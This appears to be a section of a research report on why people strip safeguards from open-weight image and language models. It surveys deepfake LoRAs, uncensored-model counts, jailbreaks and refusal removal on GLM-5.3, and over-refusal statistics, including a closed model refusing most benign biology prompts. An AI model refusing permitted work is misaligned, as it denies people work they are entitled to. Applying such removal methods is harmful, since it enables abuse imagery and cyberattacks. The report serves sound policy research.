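Rando and colleagues had argued that carefully selecting the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI took this approach with Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, an automatic classifier estimated how likely each training picture was to be unsafe, and the cut-off was 0.1, so a picture rated 15% likely to be unsafe was left out. Microsoft calls this threshold "conservative" in its listing for version 2.1.

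Many users objected to the filtered data, even though it added no computation at runtime. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported accusations of censorship and restricting artistic freedom. A community called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators compared the technology to a paintbrush, which doesn't limit what an artist can draw.

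Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the decision as a way to protect children. He argued that a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual content looks like can combine the two, so a developer of an open model has to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". He said that no critic had explained why a model should include both.

The reaction is good evidence that people will object to a safeguard with no runtime cost, but some of the anger was about a different change that arrived at the same time. Users found that adding a popular artist's name to a prompt no longer gave the expected style. Mostaque attributed this to a new text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, and denied that the company had removed artists' work.

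Mostaque also told critics that they could train the sexual content back in, since adding something to a model is much easier than taking it out. He compared the model to a pizza base on which the community could put its own toppings. Users could also simply stay with the old version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later. That version also had modest hardware needs and a large stock of add-ons, so nudity alone doesn't explain its popularity. *Stable Diffusion*, a review by the child-safety charity Common Sense Media, notes that people could likewise remove the protections in a July 2023 update or avoid them by using an earlier release.

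### Further training and the trade in add-ons

Most of the later research counts modified models. Modifying a model is different from removing a filter, and doesn't require it. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as training a small add-on file that changes the behaviour of a larger model. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) The original weights $W$ stay as they are, and the add-on contributes a correction made from two thin matrices:

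$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the add-on contains 96,000, about 1% as many. Their small size makes LoRAs quick to train on a home computer and easy to share. Many let a model draw in a particular style or draw a fictional character. Others let it draw a real person's face, or sexual content that the developer left out.

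A LoRA doesn't affect a separate filter, so the 2022 filter, if running, would black out a nude picture even if the user had loaded a sexual LoRA. The popularity of sexual LoRAs is therefore indirect evidence that many people run image models without a filter, though not that they removed one. The popularity of celebrity-face LoRAs isn't evidence of either, because the filter didn't check who was in the picture.

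Hawkins and colleagues counted model files made to depict particular people on Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They used names, tags, descriptions and download figures, and generated no pictures. At the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 per model on average. Four-fifths were LoRAs. One user had uploaded 975 such files. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Training a file could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

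It is hard to tell from these data how many of the files were meant for sexual pictures. Creators tagged 14.5% as "sexy" and 0.2% as "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid the more explicit tag. The true share is probably well above 0.2%, and the tags don't give an upper limit.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding rarely used files. Flux is an earlier model family from the makers of FLUX.2.

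| Base model | Variants labelled | Openly sexual | Made to depict a real person | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 411 (4%) | 810 (7%) | 90% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 208 (5%) | 1,271 (29%) | 69% |

Of the models that depicted a real person, 96% depicted women. On Hugging Face, sexual models made up about 5% of Stable Diffusion variants but 9% of their downloads, and about 3% of Flux variants but 13% of their downloads. In December 2024, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

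Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The news outlet Transformer found similar files in its own investigation that month. It later updated its article, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, to report that Hugging Face had taken down some of the files Transformer had pointed out, but not all.

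In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had posted more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names showed that the LoRAs were meant for an image model used mostly for pornography. This is strong evidence of intent, which tags on Civitai seldom provide. Transformer counted the tools on offer but did not report how many pictures people had made with them.

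The pattern has recurred with video. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched harmless and sexual online communities for the names of ten popular families of open-weight video models. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 16% of the hits in the harmless Reddit forums and 40% in the sexual ones. Among model files on Civitai and an archive of it, the shares were 41% and 62%. Among finished videos on Civitai, however, they were 91% and 94%, so Wan was hardly more dominant in sexual videos than in others. The searches cover all adult content, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a stand-in for non-consensual content.

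Kamachee and colleagues attribute the rapid rise in image-model misuse in 2022 only partly to filter removal. Stable Diffusion had open weights, weak safeguards and pornography in its training data, but early misuse was mostly confined to celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let users train a model to generate a new face from three to five photographs, and private individuals became targets too. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 that April as a hosted service, with filtered training data and checks on prompts and outputs. Some sexual images still got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake nudes of particular people on a large scale.

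### What investigators find in circulation

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to examine child abuse imagery, measures harmful use more directly. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The total grew by only 14%, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

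From those figures, the 2024 total works out to about 7,000, nearly all still images. If the 2025 total includes every video, the number of still images counted fell to about 4,600. Offenders may not have made fewer, because the counts depend on what the public reports and where analysts look, and much of the material never leaves private devices or encrypted networks.

The Foundation doesn't record whether the maker of an image had removed a filter, but it reports that downloadable models remain the "tool of choice" for these offenders because they run locally, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. On some dark-web forums, users advise each other against hosted models and ban people who try them, for fear that a company will keep records and identify them. These offenders value secrecy above all, which corresponds to a low expected penalty $s$ in the rule for removal. Many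 also train models further. On one forum, analysts counted 202 add-on models in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

### Lawful uses and hosted tools

Most modified image models have no obvious connection to abuse. Nine-tenths of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled had names and descriptions that suggested neither sexual content nor the likeness of a real person. Some that looked harmless surely weren't, but the figure is consistent with the wide use of these models in illustration, animation and design.

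Adult content is also lawful in many places when it involves consenting or fictional people. A fake nude is harmful because the person in it didn't consent, and a filter that examines only the picture can't detect that. The 2022 filter would block both a painter's nude study and a fake nude of a classmate, but it would allow a humiliating picture of the same classmate clothed. It would presumably also block an illustrator's pictures of anatomy or skin disease, although no tests of this filter covered medical pictures. For users such as the painter and the illustrator, $v$ is high and the harm to others is close to zero, so switching the filter off does more good than harm.

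People can also abuse image models without downloading them, through Spaces, small applications that users publish on Hugging Face and anyone can run in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, mostly with the Stable Diffusion filter from 2022, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The researchers also tried nine leading image-editing models with a simple request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

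To see what people ask for, the researchers published image-editing Spaces that logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Celebrities appeared in only 3.6% of all requests. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

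Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73% as a lower bound for such tools, since they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because people whose requests are refused by well-known photo editors have to keep trying obscure ones, while people who only want to remove a background can use any well-known editor. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even half that share would be alarming for free tools on a mainstream website.

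The people who sent these requests hadn't downloaded any weights or disabled anything. The Spaces depended on open-weight models, but their creators, or Hugging Face itself, could have added the missing safeguard. Individual creators choose the safeguards on Spaces, and few of them have as much to lose as a large host.

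## Evidence from language-model communities

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could switch off. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that downloaded language models usually come without a filter. People who "uncensor" these models therefore try to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights.

People can weaken learned refusal by adjusting a trained model's weights, without retraining it from scratch. This saves hardly any time or memory when the model runs, because learned refusal usually adds almost no computation. The spread of uncensored models is therefore poor evidence that people remove safeguards to save computation, and users' motives need separate evidence. Their spread is some evidence about the use of filters, since someone who seeks out a model that doesn't refuse is unlikely to install a guard model that blocks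 the same requests.

### Originals and repackaged copies

The most detailed survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known for uncensored models, which yielded 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page with its own set of files, so one model can appear in many of them. The company then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the candidates.

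| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False hits | 5,367 |

The originals and copies appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. To repackage a model, someone compresses its weights and saves them in a format suited to home computers. They don't need to know how to remove refusals, because the refusals are already gone. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which many laptops can hold once compressed, made up 41% of the entries.

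On average, each original had 2.4 repackaged copies, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from a single producer, or more than nine copies of each. Without that producer, the average falls to

$$\frac{8{,}164 - 1{,}800}{3{,}471 - 192} \approx 1.9.$$

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, but only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Some repackagers take requests from users and automate much of the conversion. Three accounts published 52% of all the copies. These may be only two operations, because the owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the team behind the largest. Uncensored models make up only about 6% of the third-largest account's output.

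Deleting a model's page from a hosting site has limited effect if other people have already copied the model. One of the three large accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the survey, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models are still circulating elsewhere.

In November 2025, a new program automated most of the work of making an uncensored model, which until then had required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, that what had been a job for a senior data scientist could now be done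 on a $400 laptop.

The program doesn't account for the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 55.5% of November's originals to it, and 54% of those in early 2026. If its share was about 54% throughout, it produced roughly 183 of the 338 monthly originals. The other 155 are still well above the earlier average of 89. That average covers nearly two years, so production may already have been growing before the program appeared. The program's true share could also be higher, because 21% of originals include no information about how they were made.

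### Applications that use uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main website for sharing computer code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. The researchers had used GPT-5 to classify the Hugging Face results, and they also relied on automated sorting for the applications. They report that 411 of them, or 25%, are explicitly malicious.

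The other 75% were classed as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The researchers report no category for harmless applications, although general chatbots made up 37% of the total and document-processing programs 16%. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, so the 25% does not measure hacking tools alone. The collection contained 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 programs in the malicious category would be something else.

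The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal program appeared, so a larger supply of models from that program can't have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to a popular program for running models at home, which has its own library and can download an uncensored model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this home program, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models, available in the library by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, so adding more uncensored models to the many already available probably makes little difference to them.

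Few of these applications have attracted much attention. GitHub users give stars to bookmark projects they like, and these applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. The 92 applications for sexual role-play and storytelling average fewer than four. An application can have many users but few stars, especially if people use it through a messaging service, as they do with 110 of these applications. Still, a typical application on the list looks more like a personal project than a widely used service.

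The survey has serious limits. GPT-5 reviewed the material once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown and the counts could be too high or too low. The search covered only Hugging Face and public GitHub projects, and missed Chinese hosting sites, private collections and direct downloads. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the survey probably undercounted applications in languages other than English.

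### Why three surveys give different totals

Two earlier studies counted uncensored models on Hugging Face in different ways. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for 18 keywords, including two spellings of "role-play". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models that might not be described as such. They collected 17,104 models, mostly through search terms, and recorded which models and datasets each one was built from. A model trained on a dataset full of harmful answers, for example, is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't mention this. They then trained a classifier on about 2,400 labelled models and used it to classify the rest based on their links to other models and datasets.

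| Survey | Data up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Modified models, copies, and models released without safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies, including role-play models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | Originals and copies |

The results of the last two surveys differ less than they appear to. At 89 a month for 22 months, producers had made about 1,960 originals by the end of October 2025. Adding 2.35 copies of each, the unrounded average, gives roughly 6,600 repositories. Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 also includes models from 2023 and role-play models that may have lost no safeguards, which could easily explain the difference.

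Lin and colleagues use a broader definition, calling a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an early general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without such safeguards. At least seven of the ten most downloaded models appear to be developers' own releases rather than modified copies. Those seven account for about 73 million of the list's roughly 179 million downloads, or 40%. This definition makes sense for studying what criminals can obtain, but not for measuring how often people remove safeguards.

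Later counts rely on the labels that uploaders choose. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models in July with any of three common tags for missing safeguards. Both figures are well below the 11,635 that 10a Labs had found by March. Tag searches probably miss many models because their uploaders don't use these tags, which is a more likely explanation than the supply halving in a few months.

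### How often uncensored models still refuse

Because a model's name or description doesn't show whether it will answer harmful requests, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models answered 80.0% of them at least in part, and the ordinary models answered 19.2%. The study's September 2025 preprint reported 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs quotes the preprint's figure for modified models. For the journal version, GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own yes-or-no judgements on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

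One of the five ordinary models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 39% of the prompts, which raised the group's average considerably. The other four averaged about 14%. The gap between ordinary and modified models is therefore probably wider for developers who put more work into making their models refuse.

Some of the test prompts asked for things that break Chinese rules but are ordinary political speech elsewhere, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, so the 80% does not measure help with crime alone. In the harmful-instructions category, which included phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

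Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 other prompts. Uncensored models answered 69.3% of them, compared with 23.1% for ordinary models. For malware prompts, the rates were 89% and 30%. The team counted any response that contained none of 227 standard refusal phrases as an answer, so a vague or useless reply would also count. But they also had two other language models rate how harmful the responses were from 1 to 5, and the averages were above 4 for uncensored models and below 2 for ordinary ones. The difference is too large for the choice of phrases alone to explain.

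In both studies, "uncensored" models still refused or failed to answer a fifth to a third of harmful requests. Size made no consistent difference in Sokhansanj's test, where some models with 14 billion parameters did as well as much larger ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were blank or nonsensical, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that removing safeguards doesn't require giving up capability. This is rather weak evidence, because the test contained only unsafe prompts, and a model can still write fluently after becoming worse at mathematics or programming.

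### GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed

The surveys mostly cover small models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026, is far more capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied it at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards running.

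Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests, the Anthropic researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, and the modified model then complied with every harmful request. Vonk (2026) puts the cost of the removal at about $1,200 in *Open weights, no brakes*. That is a lot of money for a hobbyist, but it comes to $1.20 per person if 1,000 people download the modified model.

GLM-5.3 matters more than most uncensored models because it can do more once it complies. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

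| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in a browser component | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% |

On the first test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12.2% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero on the second test. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

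Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Other organisations have confirmed some of its findings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability 12 days before Anthropic's. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

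These tests support Anthropic's view of what GLM-5.3 can do, but they did not repeat the removal test. The result of that test is still easy to believe, because Hossain and colleagues made all 21 of the smaller models they tested comply with harmful requests. People have also published their own modified copies of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face took one down in early October, after its uploader marketed it for attacks, but that others were still available in November. The uploader of one remaining copy reports that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, so the community may have removed the safeguards slightly less thoroughly than Anthropic did.

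Most people could not run the largest open-weight models on a home computer, and Sokhansanj points out that these models may still need cloud servers. But renting a server doesn't restore the safeguards of a hosted service, because the renter still chooses which model and filters to run.

### From repositories to users

None of these surveys measures how many people use uncensored models, and a repository may have thousands of users or none. Most producers made little effort to build an audience, and 61% of those in the 10a Labs survey published a single model.

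Downloads are a better guide, but they don't measure the number of users either, because Hugging Face publishes them per repository, not per person. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time a new server starts, so one user can account for hundreds of downloads. Downloads can also undercount users, because a single copy can serve a whole company and Hugging Face doesn't record copies that people share through other sites.

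Downloads of uncensored models are heavily concentrated in a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts served 60.6% of these downloads, and 20 accounts served 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, but this must be an error because the top 20 alone served far more. Downloads are also skewed across individual models. The models that Lin and colleagues identified had a mean of 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% of them had more than 10,000.

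It is less clear whether people download the compressed copies or the full-size originals. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would suggest that repackaging matters much less than 10a Labs believes. The 10.1% is likely too low, perhaps by a lot, because Sokhansanj counted any model without a compression label as full-size and so probably misclassified many compressed copies. In the same study, the largest account alone served 21.5% of all downloads, and according to 10a Labs its business is publishing compressed copies.

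For the argument about releasing weights, the most useful figure would be uncensored models' share of all open-model use. Nobody has that figure, but the download data allow a rough upper limit on their share of downloads. The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. One ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million by itself, and in the data from Lin and colleagues, three Mistral models had 42.5 million between them. If Hugging Face had offered nothing else, the uncensored share would have been

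$$\frac{43.1}{43.1 + 38.4 + 42.5} \approx 35\%.$$

Hugging Face actually had more than 2 million models at the time, and the 8,608 made up about 0.4% of them, so the true share of downloads must have been much smaller. Complete data would give a somewhat higher share, because Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories and the keywords will have missed some models. The figures date from September 2025, before automated removal. Even so, most people who downloaded a language model evidently took one with its refusals intact. They may not have needed an uncensored model, since an ordinary one will answer most everyday questions.

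A small share can still mean many people. If one in every hundred downloads represented a separate person, 43.1 million downloads would mean 431,000 users, but that ratio is only a guess.

Uncensored models are much less common on hosted services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. This fits hosts' reasons for keeping safeguards, but there are exceptions. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones. Community members made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so people could also run it at home.

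### Evidence of harm

The surveys also don't measure how much harm uncensored models cause. A person can download one out of curiosity and ask it nothing dangerous, and a criminal can get help from an ordinary model. Most of the direct evidence comes from what people write about their own use.

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly about sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale there. Among 188 AI services on the open web, the team identified 52 that used uncensored models, and one of these services reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. These findings show that criminals know about the models and recommend them, but 32 listings are too few to indicate how often people use the models to commit crimes.

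WYSU reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It also reports that several people on X said they had generated pornography. Nobody has confirmed that the first claim was true or that the model's answers were any good.

Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a US counterterrorism centre, worries more about modified models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. Some respond to a violent plan with cheerful approval, and Hunter fears what this could do to an isolated person. A test that counts refusals wouldn't measure this effect, because reluctant and enthusiastic answers both count as non-refusals.

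The same models also have protective uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter says that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The GitHub code for an application that writes phishing emails would look much the same whether it belonged to a fraudster or to a company that trains its staff to recognise such emails.

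## Is it the runtime cost or the restriction that users reject?

Someone who switches off a filter regains the time and memory it used, and can also make the requests it blocked. You can't tell from the removal alone which of these the person wanted. The removal rule represents the first as $c$ and the second as $v$, and the difference matters because engineers can reduce $c$ a great deal without changing $v$.

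If runtime cost drives removal, we would expect people to remove slow safeguards more often than fast ones. Removal would be most common on machines with little memory, and would become rarer as safeguards came to need less computation. Hardly anyone would remove a safeguard that uses no computation. If people object to the restriction, we would expect them to remove such safeguards too, on any machine, and some would pay extra for a model that doesn't refuse. Both explanations can be true, even of the same person.

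### Safeguards that cost the user nothing to run

Learned refusal is the clearest test of whether users reject the runtime cost or the restriction, because it adds almost no computation. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted thousands of models from which people had removed it anyway.

Removing refusals can increase the computation. Suppose a refusal takes 40 tokens and a full answer takes 600. At roughly 16 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a home graphics card, the refusal takes 0.6 seconds and the answer takes 9.6. Runtime cost therefore can't explain why people remove refusals, although it might explain why people switch off filters.

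Hosted chatbots provide a similar test, since the host runs the safeguards. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of roughly 900 surveyed chatbot users had deliberately bypassed the limits. About 13% had done it for entertainment, 14% to explore what the chatbot could do, and 13% to get particular information (people could give several reasons). The restriction seems to have been part of the appeal for many of them. Bypassing a limit in one conversation is a smaller step than replacing a model, so the 28% does not estimate how many users would replace one.

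### What people pay for a model that doesn't refuse

OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, sells both a 24-billion-parameter language model from the French company Mistral and an uncensored version of it. The developer dphn.ai and Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, retrained the original to make the uncensored version. The prices come from OpenRouter's *Mistral* page in May 2026 and its *Venice* page in December 2026.

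| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Longest text it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | $0.05 | $0.08 | 33,000 tokens |
| Venice Uncensored | $0.20 | $0.90 | 128,000 tokens |

A customer pays $1.10 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens with the uncensored version and $0.13 with the ordinary one, a ratio of 8.5. In a long conversation, the model rereads the earlier messages at every turn, so input makes up a larger share of the tokens. If the model reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the ratio falls to 5.

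The two models are the same size and need about the same computation per token, so running costs don't explain the uncensored model's higher price. If customers mainly wanted to avoid the overhead of safeguards, a model without them should sell for less. But the uncensored model also handles longer texts, and only one host offers it, so no rival pushes the price down. The premium is best read as an upper limit on what customers pay to avoid refusals.

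Venice charges still more for a role-play model, $0.50 per million tokens read, according to 10a Labs. Hugging Face's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* page describes further training on top of the uncensored model, so some of that price presumably pays for better storytelling. The prices are also low enough that people will pay them without feeling strongly about censorship. At $0.90 per million tokens, a novel's worth of text (say 100,000 tokens) costs nine cents to write.

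Usage data also suggest that users reject the restriction. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed there in mid-2025, though only about a third for those developed in China. The study attributes role-play's overall share partly to weaker content filters. However, open-weight models are also often cheaper, which matters for conversations that run to thousands of messages, and the role-play category includes both ordinary games and adult material.

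### Where memory did decide

The runtime cost explanation is strongest for small graphics cards. InvokeAI warned in November 2022 documentation that a 4 GB card could run Stable Diffusion but not its filter at the same time, so even users who wanted the filter had to leave it off.

It is less clear that software makers dropped the filter to save memory. InvokeAI kept it as a setting. The developer of AUTOMATIC1111's interface deleted it, but the note on the change mentions only a software dependency. A low-memory version without a filter doesn't show that its maker left the filter out to save memory, since a maker who simply disliked the filter could have produced the same program.

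The memory limit has since become less strict. According to Invoke's *Low-VRAM mode* page, the program can now run image models that are too large for the graphics card, including a model of about 24 GB, by loading only part of the model at a time. This mode is on by default. A filter that once wouldn't fit in memory may now only slow the program down. If memory was the main obstacle, more owners of cards with little memory should have turned the filter on after this change. The developers could check this with a survey.

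Home users care about memory. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. Graphics memory came up in 27 threads and slow responses in nine, while only two were about content moderation. But these threads concerned the memory and speed of the models, not of their safeguards, so they don't show that users object to the cost of safeguards. The researchers also left out models whose pages were full of political argument. One of these was R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made by retraining a Chinese model to discuss topics it had avoided. People who dislike refusals are likely to gather on pages like that one.

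### The reasons people give

Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin family of uncensored models, wrote in 2023, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* quotes him comparing an AI model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owner wants. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program that automated much of the work of removing safeguards, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. Neither developer mentions speed or memory in these remarks.

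The Hugging Face page for *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* makes a more practical case to businesses, listing four problems with hosted models. The provider controls the system prompt, changes or withdraws versions, imposes one set of values on every application, and can see the customer's queries. Only the complaint about values is a reason to remove refusals. A company could solve the other three problems by running an ordinary open-weight model on its own machines.

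Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. They labelled 144 passages as being about cost, 129 about privacy, 42 about role-play and 34 about censorship. "Cost" meant expenses such as hardware, electricity and subscriptions, and none of the larger themes concerned the overhead of safeguards. But downloaded language models seldom come with a filter, so few members had any such overhead to complain about. The researchers also chose heavily discussed threads on selected topics, so the counts are not a ranking of home users' motives in general.

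Some forum members thought that censorship made models reason worse. They were complaining about lost ability, a side effect that a faster safeguard wouldn't fix. Others wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play, and one compared a restricted model to a dull knife.

These motives call for different remedies, and only one of them calls for a cheaper safeguard.

| Complaint or aim | What might satisfy the user without removal |
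|---|---|
| The safeguard is slow or takes too much memory | A smaller, faster safeguard |
| It stops harmless requests | A more accurate safeguard |
| The user wants prohibited content | Very little, unless the rules change |
| The user rejects the company's values | Rules the user can edit |
| The user wants privacy | An ordinary model run at home |
| Research requires dangerous material | Vetted access to a less restricted model |

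People download models for privacy, but that is a poor reason to remove the models' safeguards, since a filter on the user's own computer doesn't have to send data anywhere.

The objection to a company's values has some basis in fact. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for subjects that open-weight models refuse to discuss, and found that these vary considerably between models. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers in line with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The same search did not elicit refusals of this kind from Perplexity's retrained version, but they reappeared in a compressed copy. Compressing a model to save memory may therefore restore restrictions that a developer had removed.

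### How often open models refuse by mistake

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how often models refuse prompts in everyday use. Beam's developers ran three open-weight models on 100,000 real chatbot prompts from a collection that leaves out toxic ones. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and the larger gpt-oss model 4.3%. Some of these prompts may still have deserved a refusal, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

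At those rates, someone who sends 200 prompts a week would get five to nine refusals. If each wasted 35 seconds, as in the earlier image filter example, they would lose three to five minutes a week. That is a minor nuisance, but it could be enough to make them switch to an uncensored copy, since downloading one can take a single command.

Mistaken refusals can be much more common on particular tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models that had to judge texts while playing a person from a given social group. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 wrongly refused 7.7% of the time when judging politeness and 13.2% when judging offensiveness. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than their predecessors, while newer Gemma models refused more often. The supply of uncensored models grew even as the popular Llama and Qwen families improved, which suggests that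 mistaken refusals are not the main reason for uncensoring, although easier tools account for much of that growth.

People frustrated by refusals can also switch to open-weight models without removing their safeguards. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of them, including 92% of the benign ones. Among open-weight models, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Their refusal rates rose to 36% and 31% under one alternative framing of the prompts, so the result depends on wording. Still, a biologist tired of refusals could often avoid them by switching to an unmodified open-weight model.

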